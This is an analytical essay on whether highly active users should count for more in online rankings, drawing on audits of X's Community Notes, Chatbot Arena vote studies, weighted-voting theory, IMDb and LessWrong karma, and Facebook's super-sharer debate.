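In 2020, before the recent work on Community Notes, Papakyriakopoulos, Serrano and Hegelich studied heavy users on the Facebook pages of German political parties. They argued that these "hyperactive" users had different interests from other users and that recommender systems could pass this bias on to everyone.

But heavy users can supply a large share of the data and barely change a result. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer, or say that both are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million of these votes from 2023 and 2024. The most active 1% of voters cast 22% of them. For the same two unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, or by 1.65 when the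 most active 1% were excluded.

In the same month, however, people who had already cast at least ten votes were 2.56 points more likely than others to reject both answers. Heavy users can therefore bias the level of a measure without biasing its trend, so an audit should recompute the particular result that people will use. Chen and colleagues also had to identify voters by network address, which can make several people on a shared office connection look like one heavy user, or one person who votes from home and from work look like two lighter users.

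### How Community Notes scores a note

Outsiders can audit Community Notes because X publishes the ratings and the scoring code. The program began in January 2021 as Birdwatch. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first large-scale initiative of its kind. Only participants see a note at first, and they rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Everyone on X sees it if its score is high enough. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), X originally used majority rule and replaced it with a "bridging" algorithm, which looks for agreement between people who usually disagree.

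Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, set out the model. It predicts the rating that rater u gives to note n as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.

Here μ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, and i_u is how lenient the rater is. The numbers f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a single line that the algorithm infers from past ratings, and that often resembles a political spectrum. If both have the same sign, the rater tends to like the note. The last term, i_n, is the helpfulness that neither leniency nor viewpoint explains. The algorithm picks the values that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors over all ratings, plus a penalty of 0.15 times the square of each i and 0.03 times the square of each f. Because the penalty on i is five times as high, the algorithm tends to explain ratings by viewpoint where it can. X publishes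 a note if i_n is above 0.4 and f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5, according to the basic criterion in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025).

A simplified calculation shows what this does to individual ratings. Keep the raters' positions fixed, and suppose that four raters at f_u = 1 each rate a note 0.5 higher than μ and their leniency predict. The best fit is f_n ≈ 0.41 and i_n ≈ 0.08, so the note stays hidden, since its support comes from one side. Now a fifth rater arrives, with three possible results:

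- A rater at f_u = 1 who likes the note as much as the others leaves i_n at about 0.08.
- A rater at f_u = −1 who likes it as much raises i_n to about 0.48, and X publishes the note.
- A rater at f_u = −1 who rates it 0.5 lower than predicted brings i_n down to about zero.

A rating from the side that has not yet rated can therefore decide the outcome alone, while another from the side that already has makes little difference.

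The algorithm doesn't add up votes, and nobody can rate a note twice, but a rater's activity still affects the scores in several ways. People who rate thousands of notes more often supply the scarce rating from the other side. They also contribute thousands of terms to the sum of errors, as heavy users do in a recommender trained on every interaction. Their ratings help determine where notes fall on the line, which in turn helps determine where other raters fall, and those raters' positions affect the scores of notes that the heavy rater never saw.

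X's safeguards may strengthen the effect. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* describes a filter that removes raters whose ratings consistently conflict with the final decisions. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) examines a similar score, Rating Impact, which rises when a rater agrees with a note's final status and falls otherwise. New contributors must reach a minimum score before they can write notes, which the paper warns may push people to rate as they expect others to. The score may also favor heavy raters, because people whose ratings helped decide a note's status are more likely to agree with it.

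As with clicks, the result of the swap test depends on what the raters swap. The algorithm uses no names or personal attributes, so if two raters exchange their entire rating records, every note's score stays the same. If they exchange only their opinions and each still rates as many notes as before, the scores can change.

### What audits of Community Notes found

Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, carried out most of the audit described above on the full public record up to December 2025, about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million raters. The Gini coefficient of rating activity is 0.78, and 20% of the raters gave about 80% of the ratings. Calculated for each year separately, the coefficient rose from 0.69 in 2021 to 0.81 in 2023 and was 0.79 in 2024 and 2025, so rating has not become more equal, although monthly note writing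 seems to have.

Heavy raters also return to the same authors. As a rater submits more ratings, the number of different authors whose posts they have rated levels off at about 430, compared with 970 when Nudo and colleagues shuffled the authors at random.

To measure raters' political leanings, they used the 18 million ratings of notes on posts by accounts with a known leaning toward the Democrats or the Republicans. For example, rating a critical note on a Democrat's post as helpful counts as a Republican signal, and rating it as unhelpful counts as a Democratic one. A rater's leaning is the balance of these signals, from −1 to 1. They divided raters into tenths by activity, fitted two overlapping bell curves to the leanings within each tenth, and measured the distance between the peaks relative to the curves' width. A value above 2 indicates two separate groups. The value was between 2.7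 and 2.9 for the four least active tenths, 3.63 for the second most active and 4.17 for the most active, whose members also leaned Republican on the whole.

Heavy raters seem more partisan, but the measure probably exaggerates the difference. A leaning based on 30 ratings, the minimum for inclusion, is much less precise than one based on 3,000. This widens the peaks for light raters and makes their camps look less distinct, even if light raters are in fact as divided as heavy ones. The measure also depends on which posts attract notes. Someone who finds nearly every critical note helpful will look like an opponent of whichever party's posts receive more of them.

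For the removal test, Nudo and colleagues reran X's own code without the most active raters. With the top 10 raters removed, 4,587 of the 152,565 notes on public display (3%) lost that status, and another 7,768 notes were no longer rated unhelpful. With the top 10,000 removed, the Jaccard similarity between the old and new sets of notes rated unhelpful fell to 69%.

The preprint describes these 10,000 people as about 0.007% of all raters, but 10,000 out of 1.3 million is 0.0077, or about 0.8%. The group of ten is likewise 0.0008% of raters, not 0.000008%. The result for the ten is still striking, but it is much less surprising that the most active 0.8% of raters affect many notes, since a fifth of the raters do four fifths of the rating.

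A more serious limitation is that the preprint has no random-removal control. Deleting ten random raters would probably change very little, since most raters give few ratings, so a more informative control would delete as many random ratings as the top ten raters gave. Any such deletion shifts the fit slightly and pushes some notes across the 0.4 threshold. Without knowing how many, one can't say how much of the 3% is due to these particular raters. The result shows that the published notes are sensitive to a few raters' participation, but it doesn't prove that those raters have unequal weight. A later version, *On the Vulnerability of Community Notes to Participation Concentration*, appeared in the proceedings of the ESORICS 2026 security conference and is worth checking for such a control before citing the 3%.

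The simulation also rescores every note, whereas X normally locks a note's status after two weeks. The 4,587 figure is therefore an estimate of how many notes would have had a different status if the ten people had never taken part, not how many would disappear from X if they quit now.

Other studies suggest that many notes are close to the threshold. Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024, and 30.2% of them later lost their helpful status. The number of ratings rose by 39% when a note appeared, and by 90% for notes that later disappeared. Raters whose past ratings resembled those of the note's writer became more supportive, and raters with opposite records became more critical.

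Chuai and colleagues then reran the scoring without the ratings that the opposed group gave after notes appeared. This group supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in the four hours before and after a note appeared, but removing its ratings raised the scores of the vanished notes more than those of any other notes. This fits the calculation above, in which one rating from the other side is decisive. However, removing critics raises support under almost any rule. Chuai and colleagues also did not select these raters by activity, so the result concerns the weight of viewpoints and is only weak evidence about heavy users.

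*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* tests the algorithm on simulated raters whose true opinions the researchers know. In these simulations, the algorithm suppresses many helpful notes, and a minority of 5% to 20% bad raters can deliberately block particular helpful notes. That is far more than ten people, but their task is harder because they have to block chosen notes, whereas Nudo and colleagues counted any note that changed.

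In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) studied 1.9 million notes and compared the line on which the algorithm places viewpoints with independent estimates of people's ideology in 13 countries. The line captured the main political divide in each country, so the algorithm does find support across camps. For the same reason, it leaves polarizing posts without notes more often, including in the 2024 elections in the United States, Britain and France and the 2025 election in Germany. Partisan heavy raters are less of a worry when they vote with their own side, because the algorithm attributes most of their support to viewpoint and discounts it. They gain influence mainly by withholding agreement or by supporting notes that few others on their side have rated.

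### Close contests are fragile even when votes are equal

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) examined 57,477 early votes from Chatbot Arena and found that deleting two of them, or 0.003%, swaps the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4.

Deleting two votes can change a ranking even when no voter has more power than any other. Suppose 57,477 people vote once each between A and B, and A wins by 28,739 to 28,738. Deleting any two votes for A, again 0.003% of the total, puts B ahead. Yet the rule is plain majority rule, and exchanging any two ballots doesn't change the result. The percentage is so small because the margin is one vote and the deleted votes were chosen to do the most damage. Deleting two votes at random would put B ahead only about a quarter of the time.

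Chatbot Arena ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes rather than by counting them directly. This gives each language model a score θ and assumes that model i beats model j with probability 1/(1 + e^(θ_j − θ_i)). The fitted scores are those that make the recorded votes most probable. Each vote pulls on a model's score in proportion to the difference between the actual result and the predicted probability. If a model had a 95% chance of winning, a loss pulls its score down with a strength of 0.95 and a win pulls it up with a strength of only 0.05, while against an equal opponent either result pulls with a strength of 0.5. In each of the two votes that Huang and colleagues deleted, one of the two GPT-4 versions had lost to a far weaker model. A search through tens of thousands of votes for the most surprising results will usually find a few that affect the ranking.

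Their other tests confirm that the margin is the main cause. After they removed all the second-placed model's games, it took 38 deletions to dislodge the leader, and after they removed the games of the second to fifth models, it took 63. On MT-bench, a smaller comparison with carefully chosen questions and expert judges, they had to delete 92 of 3,355 votes (2.74%). They also found that 17 of 109,892 games decide which professional basketball team ranks first, which can't be due to heavy voters because basketball rankings have no voters.

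Random deletion had much less effect. When Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575, the leader stayed in first place in 77 of 100 trials. In the other eight datasets, the leader stayed first in every trial. An audit therefore needs random removal as a baseline. Searching for the worst deletion measures how close the contest was, while deleting voters instead of votes measures how much the ranking depends on who is active.

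A leaderboard can declare a tie when the margin is narrow. Chatbot Arena also publishes rankings that give models the same place if their confidence intervals overlap. These rankings were still sensitive to deletions, but changing which model was in first place took 29 deletions instead of two.

### When extreme views bring more activity

A single audit captures one moment, but rankings also influence what people click next. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) models this feedback when people with extreme views engage more. Users and items have positions on a line, and most lie near the middle. Users arrive one at a time, see the items in order of popularity and click one. Higher-placed items attract more clicks, and many users prefer items from their own side. A click adds 1 to an item's popularity. If the user also "highlights" the item, for example by liking or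 sharing it, the click adds 1 + η, where the platform chooses η.

Extreme views enter through the probability that a user is willing to highlight anything at all. It is

1 − exp(−d^(2α) / (2α)),

where d is the user's distance from the middle in standard deviations and α is at least 1. For α = 1, the probability is zero in the exact middle, 39% at one standard deviation and 86% at two. Users highlight only items within half a standard deviation of their own position. The most highlighted items then lie about 1.2 standard deviations from the middle, on both sides, because people closer in seldom highlight and people farther out are rare.

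If η is zero, every click counts the same and highlights don't affect the ranking. As η rises, the highlighted items climb, more people see and click on them, and the clicks raise them further. Germano and colleagues prove that total engagement, misinformation and polarization all increase with η. They measure misinformation as the average distance of clicked items from the truth, and polarization as the distance between the items that left-leaning and right-leaning users click on. Personalized rankings, which give less weight to clicks from the other side, polarize users further. A platform that wants engagement will therefore choose a higher η than is good for its users' information. Germano and colleagues consider a tax on highlights to lower η.

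The model's ranking is anonymous apart from the order in which users arrive, yet it differs from what a count of people would give. If a moderate and an extreme user exchange opinions, they also exchange their tendency to highlight, because that tendency depends on opinion. The ranking therefore passes the swap test even when the ballot is only an opinion. Only the test for a link between activity and opinion detects the difference.

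The result on misinformation depends on where the truth lies. In the main propositions, the truth lies at the center of opinion, so whatever helps the extremes leads people away from it. If the majority were wrong and a committed minority right, the same mechanism could spread the truth. The result on polarization doesn't depend on where the truth lies, and seems safer.

The evidence from real users is indirect. In 2018 Facebook's "Meaningful Social Interactions" update gave more weight to some forms of engagement. Germano and colleagues use surveys from Italy and the United States to compare people who used Facebook, or formed their opinions through the internet, with people who didn't, before and after the update. They conclude that it contributed to more extreme views and more hostility between political camps. This comparison removes fixed differences between the groups, but other things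 that affected mainly internet users around 2018 could also explain the change. The surveys also can't separate the effect of heavy users' extra weight from the effect of the kinds of posts that the update favored among everyone.

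## Judging whether heavy users should count for more

Suppose an audit finds that two heavy users' activity ranks X above Y, although the other eight users prefer Y. The site's owner may reply that these two know the subject best, care about it most, or do most of the work of keeping the site going. Such reasons can justify unequal weight. For example, companies count votes by share rather than by shareholder, and we leave diagnoses to doctors rather than voting on them. But these reasons justify weighting users by activity only as far as activity reflects knowledge, concern or commitment.

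### Knowing more

The case for unequal weight is strongest when a question has a right answer and everyone involved wants to find it. Suppose three moderators have to decide whether a post is a scam. One judges correctly 90% of the time, the other two 60% of the time, and they judge independently. A majority vote is right in three situations:

- All three are right: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324.
- The expert and exactly one colleague are right: 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432.
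- Only the two colleagues are right: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036.

That makes 79.2%. The group would do better to let the expert decide alone and be right 90% of the time.

If the two options are equally likely to be right beforehand and the voters judge independently, the best rule for any such group is a weighted majority in which a voter with accuracy p has weight log(p / (1 − p)). Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, both give this result.

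The formula comes from comparing how probable the votes are if x is the right answer with how probable they are if y is. If x is right, the probability is the product of p for everyone who chose x and 1 − p for everyone who chose y. If y is right, p and 1 − p are swapped. The ratio of the first probability to the second is the product of p/(1 − p) over x's supporters, divided by the same product over y's supporters. The group should choose x if this ratio is above 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so x should win if its supporters' weights, log(p/(1 − p)), add up to more than those of y's supporters.

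| Accuracy | Weight (natural logarithm) | Compared with a voter at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 1 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 2.1 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 5.4 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 11.3 |

The expert's weight of 2.20 exceeds the colleagues' combined 0.81, so the best rule for this group is a dictatorship. In other groups, a weighted vote can be more accurate than any single member. Shapley and Grofman give the example of two members who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. Simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, and the weighted rule 92.7%. Under the weighted rule, the two experts decide if they agree, and the other three break the tie if they don't.

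Anonymity can therefore reduce accuracy, but weighting votes by accuracy requires knowing how accurate the voters are. Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025), in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, call the assumption of exact knowledge "highly unrealistic", but show that rough estimates may be enough. In one example, five experts have accuracies of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The group is right 82% of the time with equal votes and 90% with ideal weights. If a judge who is right only 60% of the time estimates each expert's accuracy from how often the expert agrees with the judge, the resulting weights are far from ideal, but the group is still right 89.8% of the time.

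So a poor estimate of competence can still help, but activity may not be an estimate of competence at all. If the busiest of the three moderators is one of the two who are right 60% of the time, and casts more clicks than the others together, adding up clicks makes that person the dictator. The group is then right 60% of the time, compared with 79.2% under a plain majority vote.

Practice may well improve judgment, and someone who has checked a thousand posts for scams probably does it better than a newcomer. But weighting users by their number of actions usually gives heavy users too much weight. A heavy user would have to be right 98.3% of the time to deserve ten times the weight of a voter who is right 60% of the time, and could make only about one mistake in 400 quadrillion judgments to deserve 100 times the weight. A ratio of 100 is plausible only if light users are barely more accurate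 than a coin toss. For example, an accuracy of 98.2% would justify that ratio against a voter who is right 51% of the time.

Repeated actions also break the assumption of independence, because twenty clicks on X by one person repeat one judgment. When voters' judgments are correlated, Shapley and Grofman suggest treating each bloc as a single voter, assessing how often the bloc is right, and applying the formula to the blocs. One person's clicks on an item are the extreme case of a bloc, so together they should count as much as one opinion from that person.

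On a large site, giving heavy users more weight may add little accuracy. If 101 people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time. Shapley and Grofman expect simple majority to come near the optimum in large groups. This depends on most people being better than chance and not copying each other's mistakes. A ranking that shows everyone the running score encourages copying.

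Many ranking questions have no correct answer. Shapley and Grofman propose defining a voter's "competence" by their record of past predictions, by other voters' assessments of them, or, where no answer is correct in itself, by their agreement with what a majority of an infinitely large population would choose. For a ranking of jokes or songs, only the last definition seems usable, and it gives low competence to heavy users whose tastes differ from everyone else's. The most active Community Notes raters, who seem more polarized than the rest, would probably score poorly on it.

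### Mill's plural voting

The best-known political version of the competence argument comes from the philosopher John Stuart Mill's *Considerations on Representative Government*. Mill holds that everyone should have a voice but not an equal one. When two people with a shared interest in some business disagree, one of them has to give way at least partly, and Mill thinks it is more unjust for the better judgment to yield to the worse. He thinks nobody should be left without a vote, because that is an insult, but that only a fool would take offense at others having more votes because they know more.

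Mill would have liked to test education directly. Without a trustworthy national examination, occupation could serve as a rough substitute, if the person had practiced it successfully for, say, three years. Members of the professions and university graduates could also have two or more votes. Wealth was a different matter. Mill admits that the rich were better educated on average but calls property as a basis for extra votes "supremely odious", because accident does so much more than merit to make people rich. (He would nevertheless have kept the double votes that some property owners already had until a better test existed.)

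The scheme also requires that even the poorest person be able to earn the extra votes by passing a voluntary examination, and that the people with extra votes never be able to outvote everyone else. Mill feared both laws that favored the uneducated class and laws that the educated might pass for their own benefit.

Counting clicks meets few of these conditions. Anyone can in principle gain weight by clicking more, but a click doesn't prove knowledge, and free time depends on luck, much as money does. There is also no limit on the weight heavy users can gain, so in the ten-user example two people outweigh the other eight.

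Mill's own test can also reflect the bias of whoever writes it. His list of occupations ranks employers above laborers and bankers above tradesmen, and a laborer could fairly suspect that it measured class more than judgment. A designer who picks the "expert" users of a website is open to the same suspicion, and can less easily claim that the choice reflects more than personal taste.

### Regular voters and karma

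IMDb, the film database, gives experienced users more say. Its *Top 250 movies* ranks films "as rated by regular IMDb voters". The formula uses the number of ratings from users and the value of the ratings from regular users, and a film needs ratings from at least 25,000 users to qualify. As MEL Magazine notes, IMDb doesn't disclose how many ratings make someone a regular voter.

The filter changes the list. In *the sinners top 250* (honolulu_styles, 2025), a thread on IMDb's community forum, an IMDb employee explained that only the main Top 250 uses the filter. At the time, *Interstellar* was one place above *One Flew Over the Cuckoo's Nest* in the Top 250 but one place below it on the chart of English-language films. The thread began because the new film *Sinners* ranked above *Fargo* on the English-language chart but was missing from the Top 250, which included *Fargo*. *Sinners* later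 entered at number 250.

As far as IMDb describes its rule, a user's weight depends on passing an activity threshold, not on total activity. Each person can rate a film only once, so somebody who has rated 10,000 films needn't have more say over *Fargo* than somebody who barely qualifies as a regular voter. The rule may well be anonymous among regular voters, but it isn't anonymous among everyone who rates films, because the weight of a rating depends on whether the person who gave it is a regular voter.

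Regular voting probably shows that a person has seen many films and can compare them, and that they didn't join merely to push a new release. It doesn't show better taste, and counting only regular voters leaves out people who see one film a month and rate it thoughtfully. The best defense of the filter is probably that it makes campaigns by fans and fake accounts harder, and keeping the threshold secret helps with that. But this is a reason to check who is voting, and it would no longer justify the filter if the site could verify people another way.

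LessWrong, a discussion forum about improving human reasoning, makes no secret of its weights. Users earn "karma" when others upvote what they write, and karma determines the strength of their own votes. *Vote strength* gives the scale:

| Karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

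A strong vote requires the user to click and hold. Weight grows much more slowly than karma, and it comes from other people's approval, so it is a better proxy for judgment than a count of the user's own clicks. But weight still partly reflects activity, since a hundred comments that earn 5 points each bring as much karma as one post that earns 500. If ten newcomers have upvoted a comment, a single strong downvote from a user with the maximum weight changes its score from 10 to −6.

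*Vote strength* notes that one purpose of weighting votes was to keep waves of new users from swamping the site and its culture. This is a serious argument, because if a post attracts 5,000 visitors from elsewhere, giving each of them one vote would let people who will never return decide what the regulars see.

Czynski (2021), in *Weighted Voting Delenda Est*, criticizes the system for amplifying status. Well-known members have always influenced readers through their writing, but now they also do so through their votes, because the score shows what respected people endorse. Readers take a high score as proof that a post is right, and hiding the scores from yourself doesn't help, since you know that others see them. The remedies Czynski lists include sorting by unweighted votes, no longer counting karma from comments, and returning to one vote per person on comments.

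In the replies, a defender of the system doesn't want most people on the internet to have an equal vote there, and cites new writers who joined and gained influence as evidence that the culture isn't closed. Another commenter says weighted voting could help on balance even if social proof does some harm, provided people with more karma judge better. A third, who believes they were the first to propose weighted voting on the site, concedes that the status effect is a big downside, though not necessarily a decisive one.

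This dispute depends on whether high-karma users judge posts better, which none of the participants establishes. One commenter asks for a few excellent posts by little-known users with strangely low scores, and Czynski doesn't supply them. The defender's list of good posts doesn't settle the question either, because those posts might have done as well under equal votes. A site could test this by having a panel rate a sample of posts without seeing the authors or scores, then checking whether the weighted or the unweighted totals are closer to the panel's ratings. The panel shouldn't be drawn only from high-karma users, because the test would then assume that their judgment is better.

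An effective altruism forum uses the same system, and *Revisiting the karma system* raises a related worry. Its author had written fewer than a dozen top-level posts and could already cast votes worth five points. Karma also concentrates over time, so a fairly small group increasingly decides which discussions others notice. Members earn karma from votes, and karma makes their own votes count for more, so those who share the dominant outlook may gain voting weight just for sharing it.

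### Doing the work

Regular members can also claim extra weight because they sustain the community. Boldi, Bonchi and colleagues (2011) make the strongest version of this argument in *Viscous democracy for social networks*. In many online communities a few people do nearly all the work while others come and go, and someone who fixes one error in a collaborative project doesn't expect an equal vote on its future. Wikipedia's 2009 vote on changing its license was open only to editors who had made at least 25 edits by a certain date.

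Giving heavy users more weight makes sense for decisions about how to run a project, because the core members will have to carry them out. It makes less sense for a public ranking, because voting on posts isn't the work that keeps a forum going, and the ranking mostly serves readers who contribute nothing.

Boldi and colleagues don't trust activity as a criterion either, because commitment doesn't necessarily make someone trustworthy. They prefer to let people delegate votes to contacts they trust. Your own vote counts as 1, each person who delegates to you adds α, a number between 0 and 1, and each person who delegates to one of them adds α². With α = 0.5, a user with three direct supporters, one of whom has two supporters, has a weight of 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 3. This user counts for more because other people chose to delegate to them, and being more active would not in itself increase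 their weight.

### Caring more or having more at stake

Equal votes give the same weight to someone whose home is in danger and someone with a mild preference. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2024), in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, give an example from Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city considered allowing taller buildings to create affordable housing. Suppose 100 residents vote on the change. Ten are renters at risk of losing their homes, and each would gain 100 units of well-being from it. The other 90 are homeowners, and each would lose 1. The renters would gain 1,000 units in total and the homeowners would lose 90, but the proposal would fail by 90 votes to 10.

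Flanigan and colleagues weight each vote by how much the voter stands to gain or lose. They compare rules by distortion, the largest possible ratio between the total well-being from the best alternative and that from the winner. Without information about stakes, distortion has no upper limit under any rule that doesn't use chance. Under plurality rule with votes weighted by stakes, distortion is at most the number of alternatives, and no other rule without chance can guarantee less with the same weights. If the estimates of the stakes are off by some factor, the bound rises only by that factor. In Cambridge, a weight of 10 for renters would be far too low but would still pass the proposal, by 100 to 90.

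Clicks are an imperfect measure of how much a person has at stake in a ranking. Someone who plays a song thirty times probably likes it more than someone who plays it once. But high total activity often reflects free time more than interest in a particular item, and people also click out of anger or curiosity. Someone defamed by a false post has a great deal at stake in where it ranks, even if they don't have an account.

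Clicks also take almost no effort, so they don't force anyone to set priorities. When nobody knows the stakes, Flanigan and colleagues suggest giving each voter a fixed allotment of voting power to divide among several decisions. Suppose each Cambridge resident has 10 points to divide between housing and other issues. The renters put all 10 on housing and the homeowners put 1 on it, because they care more about the other issues. Housing then passes by 100 to 90. A point put on one issue can't go to another, so the division shows each voter's priorities. The method still assumes that voters have about the same total at stake across all the issues, and its guarantee weakens as those totals differ more.

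The share of a user's clicks that goes to each item works a little like such an allotment, because it compares the user's interest in that item with their interest in others. Dividing by the user's total clicks keeps this comparison and removes the part that measures time spent on the site.

In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) doubt that anonymity is the right requirement when a decision affects people to different degrees. They treat an AI system as a rule that turns the stated preferences of everyone with an interest in it into an answer. Some of these people may deserve more consideration because the system affects them more, but anonymity rules out giving them more. A system can also satisfy anonymity by ignoring everybody, so Bachmann and colleagues would prefer a condition that guarantees each person some real influence.

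One of their examples is a chatbot that helps school students choose a degree. The educational authorities, the parents' associations and eight institutions state preferences about it, and each institution wants prominence for its own agenda. If all ten parties counted equally, the institutions would have eight of the ten votes, which seems a poor way to advise students.

This is a good objection to requiring anonymity everywhere, but it doesn't support weighting by activity, because the most affected people aren't necessarily the most active. Bachmann and colleagues add that the weights should be decided democratically, for instance by a deliberative council with expert advisers. In Cambridge, every group could claim high stakes, and the homeowners might insist that they stood to lose 20 each. Giving everyone an equal vote on the weights is one way to settle that dispute, although the homeowners'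 majority might then refuse the renters any extra weight.

### Facebook's super-sharers

Facebook's managers argued over many of these points in 2017. The fullest account is Horwitz and Seetharaman's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020), which draws on internal documents and people familiar with the discussions. According to a 2016 internal presentation, more than a third of large German political groups on the site contained extremist content, and hyperactive users had a disproportionate influence on those groups.

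In January 2017, Carlos Gomez Uribe, who had run Netflix's recommendation system, took charge of the team responsible for the integrity of Facebook's news feed. Facebook ranked posts by engagement, so a user who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 items had more influence than one who did so on 15, and 100 times as much if every action counted equally. Hyperactive accounts were far more partisan than average. Some were on the site as much as 20 hours a day, which suggested bots or people working in shifts.

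Uribe's team proposed "Sparing Sharing", which would have reduced the spread of content that hyperactive users favored disproportionately. The far right and far left would have lost the most reach, and people in the middle would have gained influence. Facebook's data scientists also expected the change to strengthen the site's defenses against spam and coordinated manipulation.

Joel Kaplan, the head of policy, and other executives objected. According to people who knew of the comments, Kaplan asked what would happen to a Girl Scout troop whose members became super-sharers to sell cookies, and thought it unfair to hold back the platform's most dedicated users. He later didn't remember mentioning the Girl Scouts but did remember worrying about publishers with enthusiastic followings.

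The dispute went to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, who heard both sides in a short meeting. People briefed on the meeting said he approved the proposal but cut the weighting by 80%, and told staff not to bring him something like that again. If the full weighting would have halved a post's reach, for example, a fifth of that effect would have reduced it by 10%. Uribe left within the year and confirmed arguing for the proposal.

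In June 2017 Facebook publicly announced a change of this kind. In *Showing More Informative Links in News Feed*, Mosseri, then head of the feed, wrote that a "tiny group" of people routinely shared vast numbers of public posts a day, and that their links tended to include clickbait, sensationalism and misinformation. Facebook would therefore give lower priority to links that these people shared more often than regular sharers did. The change covered only links to individual pages, such as articles, and not videos, photos, status updates or whole websites. Horwitz and Seetharaman don't mention the announcement, so it is unclear how the change relates to the weakened Sparing Sharing.

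Kaplan's objection is stronger against this demotion than against equal weights. Under equal weights, a troop of twenty scouts would still count as twenty people in favor of cookies, and each scout could share as often as she liked. She would lose only the power to count as a hundred people. Demotion goes further because a share from a very active user can push a link down, which gives that user something like the negative weight that the competence formula gives to people who are usually wrong. The evidence may justify this for people who mostly spread clickbait, but a scout who shares cookie links all day can be just as active without spreading clickbait. Demotion also violates anonymity in the opposite direction, since a link would do better if an ordinary user had shared it.

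The political objection was that such changes would mostly affect conservatives. Uribe agreed that this was true in the United States but said the opposite was true in other countries. A rule that gives each person the same weight will always reduce the influence of whichever side has more super-sharers. That alone doesn't make the rule biased, unless one treats the old distribution of influence as the fair starting point. But it helps if the designers can justify the rule without referring to the posts they expect it to suppress.

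Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since adopted some of the reasoning. One reason Meta gives for its guideline on artificially boosted posts is that the feed should represent the whole community and "not only individuals excessively sharing lots of content".

### Questions that decide a case

Someone who has to judge a particular ranking can work through these questions:

1. What does the site tell readers that the ranking means? A chart called "most played this week" should count every play, including the thirtieth by the same fan. If the heading is "what our readers think", the same count is misleading.
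2. Is there a right answer? If a ranking sorts notes by accuracy, more weight for better judges can improve it. If it sorts films by how much people like them, "better judge" may mean little more than "agrees with the designer".
3. Do the heavy users judge better? Test them and the light users on the same items, with answers that neither group supplied. If the heavy users do no better, the competence argument fails for that site.
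4. How large an advantage does the evidence support? If light users are right 60% of the time and heavy users 80%, the formula gives a ratio of about 3.4. A site that gives them a ratio of 100 has to find another reason for the rest.
5. What does a person give up to gain weight? Points from a fixed allotment show priorities, and other people's delegated votes show trust. Unlimited clicks mostly show spare time, or a script.
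6. Who bears the consequences? If the people with the most at stake seldom click or have no account, the site needs a survey or some other way to hear them.
7. Can the favored users outvote everyone else together? If so, the weights exceed even the limit that Mill set for the well educated.
8. Who chose the weights, and can the people who count for less find out what they are and object? LessWrong publishes its scale, and its users argue about it in public. IMDb's casual voters can't tell how many more films they would have to rate before their votes affected the Top 250.

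## Ways to count people instead of actions

If none of the arguments for extra weight applies to a site, its owner can replace the plain sum of clicks with a method that counts people. The table shows the results of five such methods for the ten-user example, in which two heavy users click X 20 times each and eight light users click Y 3 times each.

| Method | X | Y | Weight of a heavy user relative to a light one |
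|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 40 | 24 | 6.7 |
| One vote per person per post | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| At most 10 clicks per person | 20 | 24 | 3.3 |
| Each person's share of clicks | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Logarithm, ln(1 + clicks) | 6.1 | 11.1 | 2.2 |
| Bounded effect per person (L = 0.3) | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1 |

All five methods put Y first. But if activity is a fixed trait of each user, the cap and the logarithm still violate anonymity, because a heavy user's extra weight decides the result in some other profiles. The other three methods treat the ten users equally here, though two of them can fail to do so when users click on many different posts.

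### One vote per person per post

The simplest remedy is to record whether a person clicked a post and ignore how often. If any two of the ten users swap preferences, one vote moves each way, so the totals stay the same. But the site loses all information about strength of feeling, so someone who came back to a post 20 times counts the same as someone who opened it by mistake.

This stops people from adding votes by clicking the same post repeatedly, but not by clicking many posts. Suppose X and Y are publishers, each heavy user clicked 20 different posts by X, and each light user clicked 3 different posts by Y. Every click is then a first click, so if the site ranks publishers by adding up the votes for their posts, X again leads by 40 to 24. A publisher can also gain votes by splitting one story into several posts. The limit has to apply to whatever the site ranks, which here means one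 vote per person per publisher.

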